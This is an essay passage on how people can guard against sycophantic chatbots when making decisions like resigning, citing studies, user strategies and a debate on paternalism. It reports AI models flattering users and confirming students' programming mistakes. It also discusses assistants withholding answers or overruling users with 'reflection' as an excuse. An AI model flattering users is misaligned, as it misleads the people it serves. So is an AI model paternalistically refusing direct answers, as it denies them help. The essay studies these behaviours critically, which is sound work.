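A user can write down her view before the conversation without showing it to the assistant. She then has a record of what she thought, and the assistant cannot agree with a view it has not seen. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the chatbot could see what students had written about what they thought was wrong with their programs, and the highly sycophantic chatbot confirmed their mistakes.

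There is less support for delaying a decision after getting advice. The effects of political persuasion faded over months, but that doesn't show that waiting a weekend would be enough. The case for waiting before a resignation is mostly that the wait does so little harm. Suppose a mistaken resignation would be as bad for the woman as 26 bad weeks, and waiting would mean one bad week. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that she would spot such a mistake during the wait, waiting would spare her 1.3 bad weeks on average, so it is worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 50, it would spare her only about half a week, so it isn't.

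### Hiding a leaning and asking for the opposite case

The experiments indirectly support hiding one's leaning from a chatbot. Dubois and colleagues showed that models flatter less when the user asks a question instead of stating a belief. In the number puzzle by Batista and Griffiths, people were five times as likely to find the rule when the chatbot ignored their guess as when they used the default chatbot. The same paper cites research on search engines in which people often typed queries that reflected what they already believed, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", without recognising the bias. A person may therefore have to reread a question deliberately to find the leaning in it.

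Some of the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied pretended to be somebody else to see whether ChatGPT's answer changed. Others compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini, or with books and search results. These are users' own accounts of what worked, not tests. An assistant with memory may also know the user's leaning from earlier conversations, so *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) suggests letting users limit personalisation.

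There is less evidence for asking an assistant to argue the opposite case. In the number puzzle, examples that contradicted people's guesses weren't reliably better than examples that fitted them. In *SWAY*, making a model consider the opposite suggestion worked well on the model's own answers, but the study didn't test people. The assistant's reply may also be a long one-sided list, which can be persuasive whether or not it is sound.

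Comparing replies to opposite framings may be safer than making a one-sided request. The woman could describe the same facts in two separate chats, once as someone inclined to leave and once as someone inclined to stay. If both replies mention that her savings are thin, the point probably doesn't depend on what she seemed to want. If the replies praise different choices, she can disregard the praise. The two replies could still share a factual error because they come from the same model.

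### Usage reports and reminders

Many of Cheng and colleagues' donors planned to ask for fewer verdicts after seeing a report with charts of their own use, but nobody has tested whether they did. On a scale from 1 to 7, donors agreed more that they had learned something new (6.1 on average) than that the report had made them think more carefully about how they use AI (4.8). Such reports may not change behavior, since warning labels didn't reliably change a sycophantic chatbot's influence. But a usage report describes the person's own behavior, which may make it harder to dismiss than a label.

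*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a more targeted reminder. An assistant would prompt the user to reconsider when it was about to endorse a shaky assumption, or when the user kept asking for approval. People who asked an ordinary question once would not see the reminder. The paper argues for this idea but doesn't test it.

### Applying the evidence to the resignation

The woman could combine the better-supported measures in one evening:

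1. Before opening the app, she writes down what she would do today, how sure she is and what would change her mind. She keeps the note to herself.
2. She asks a neutral question, such as what someone should find out before leaving a permanent job with $18,000 saved and monthly spending of $3,000. She includes the relevant facts, such as two unhappy years and the possibility of unpaid leave, but doesn't say that she is ready to go.
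3. She adds that she wants to work the decision out herself. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, this kind of statement reliably made replies less oracular.
4. She compares the reply with her note. If she had forgotten about health insurance, she has a reason to revise her view, but praise for her courage gives her none.
5. She waits a few days before sending the letter, and uses them to ask her employer about leave.

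If she hides her leaning, she may also hide what she cares about. For example, if she doesn't mention wanting to work with her hands, the assistant may suggest a better-paid accounts job. She can describe what she values without saying which choice she favours.

These steps are reasonable precautions, based on tests of models and studies of people doing other tasks. No study has shown that they lead to better decisions about whether to resign.

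### The charge of paternalism

A critic could reasonably object that an adult who asks for an answer should get one. On this view, an assistant that responds to "Should I resign?" with three questions about her values replaces her idea of a good decision with its developer's. Many people do want some direction, including most of Cheng and colleagues' donors.

Withholding an answer can also do harm. Someone with chest pain needs to be told to get emergency help. If a woman asks whether it is normal for her partner to read her messages and control her money, a balanced list of interpretations could add to the doubts he has taught her to have. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation deliberately, and they argue that removing it entirely may be misguided.

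Reflection also takes time and energy. The donor who blamed "decision overwhelm" might get more from one clear suggestion than from being guided through careful self-examination. An assistant that has good grounds for an opinion but hides it behind leading questions is not being fully candid.

The usual reply is that the right form of help depends on the question and on what the person would endorse on reflection. People should get direct answers to factual questions and in emergencies. When a question depends on the person's values, people may want something different from what they ask for in the moment. Many of the donors said they used AI more than they would like, and the raters' preferences shifted when the researchers asked them to think about forming their own view. The first group's choices aren't necessarily a better guide to what people want than the second group's.

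But "what she would endorse on reflection" can become an excuse for overruling the user. The assistant has to guess what she would endorse, and it may be confident after reading only two paragraphs from her. A developer could defend almost any unhelpful reply by claiming that she would be grateful later. The standard is safest when the assistant can ask which kind of help she wants, accept her answer and let her change it. Answering takes her a few seconds.

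The same objection applies to flattery. An assistant that doesn't mention the woman's low savings because she sounds excited has also decided what she can cope with. Mentioning them leaves her freer than either flattery or an instruction to stay, because she can take them into account or decide that they don't matter.

Direct answers and personal choice are also easier to combine than the dispute suggests. After two years, the woman might reasonably say that she has reflected enough and wants an opinion. The assistant could tell her that if she could tolerate six months of falling savings and her employer refuses unpaid leave, then in her place it would resign once she had a few paying customers. It could add that if losing her salary would keep her awake at night, it would stay in the job and repair furniture at weekends. Both recommendations are clear, and she still has to decide which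 description fits her.
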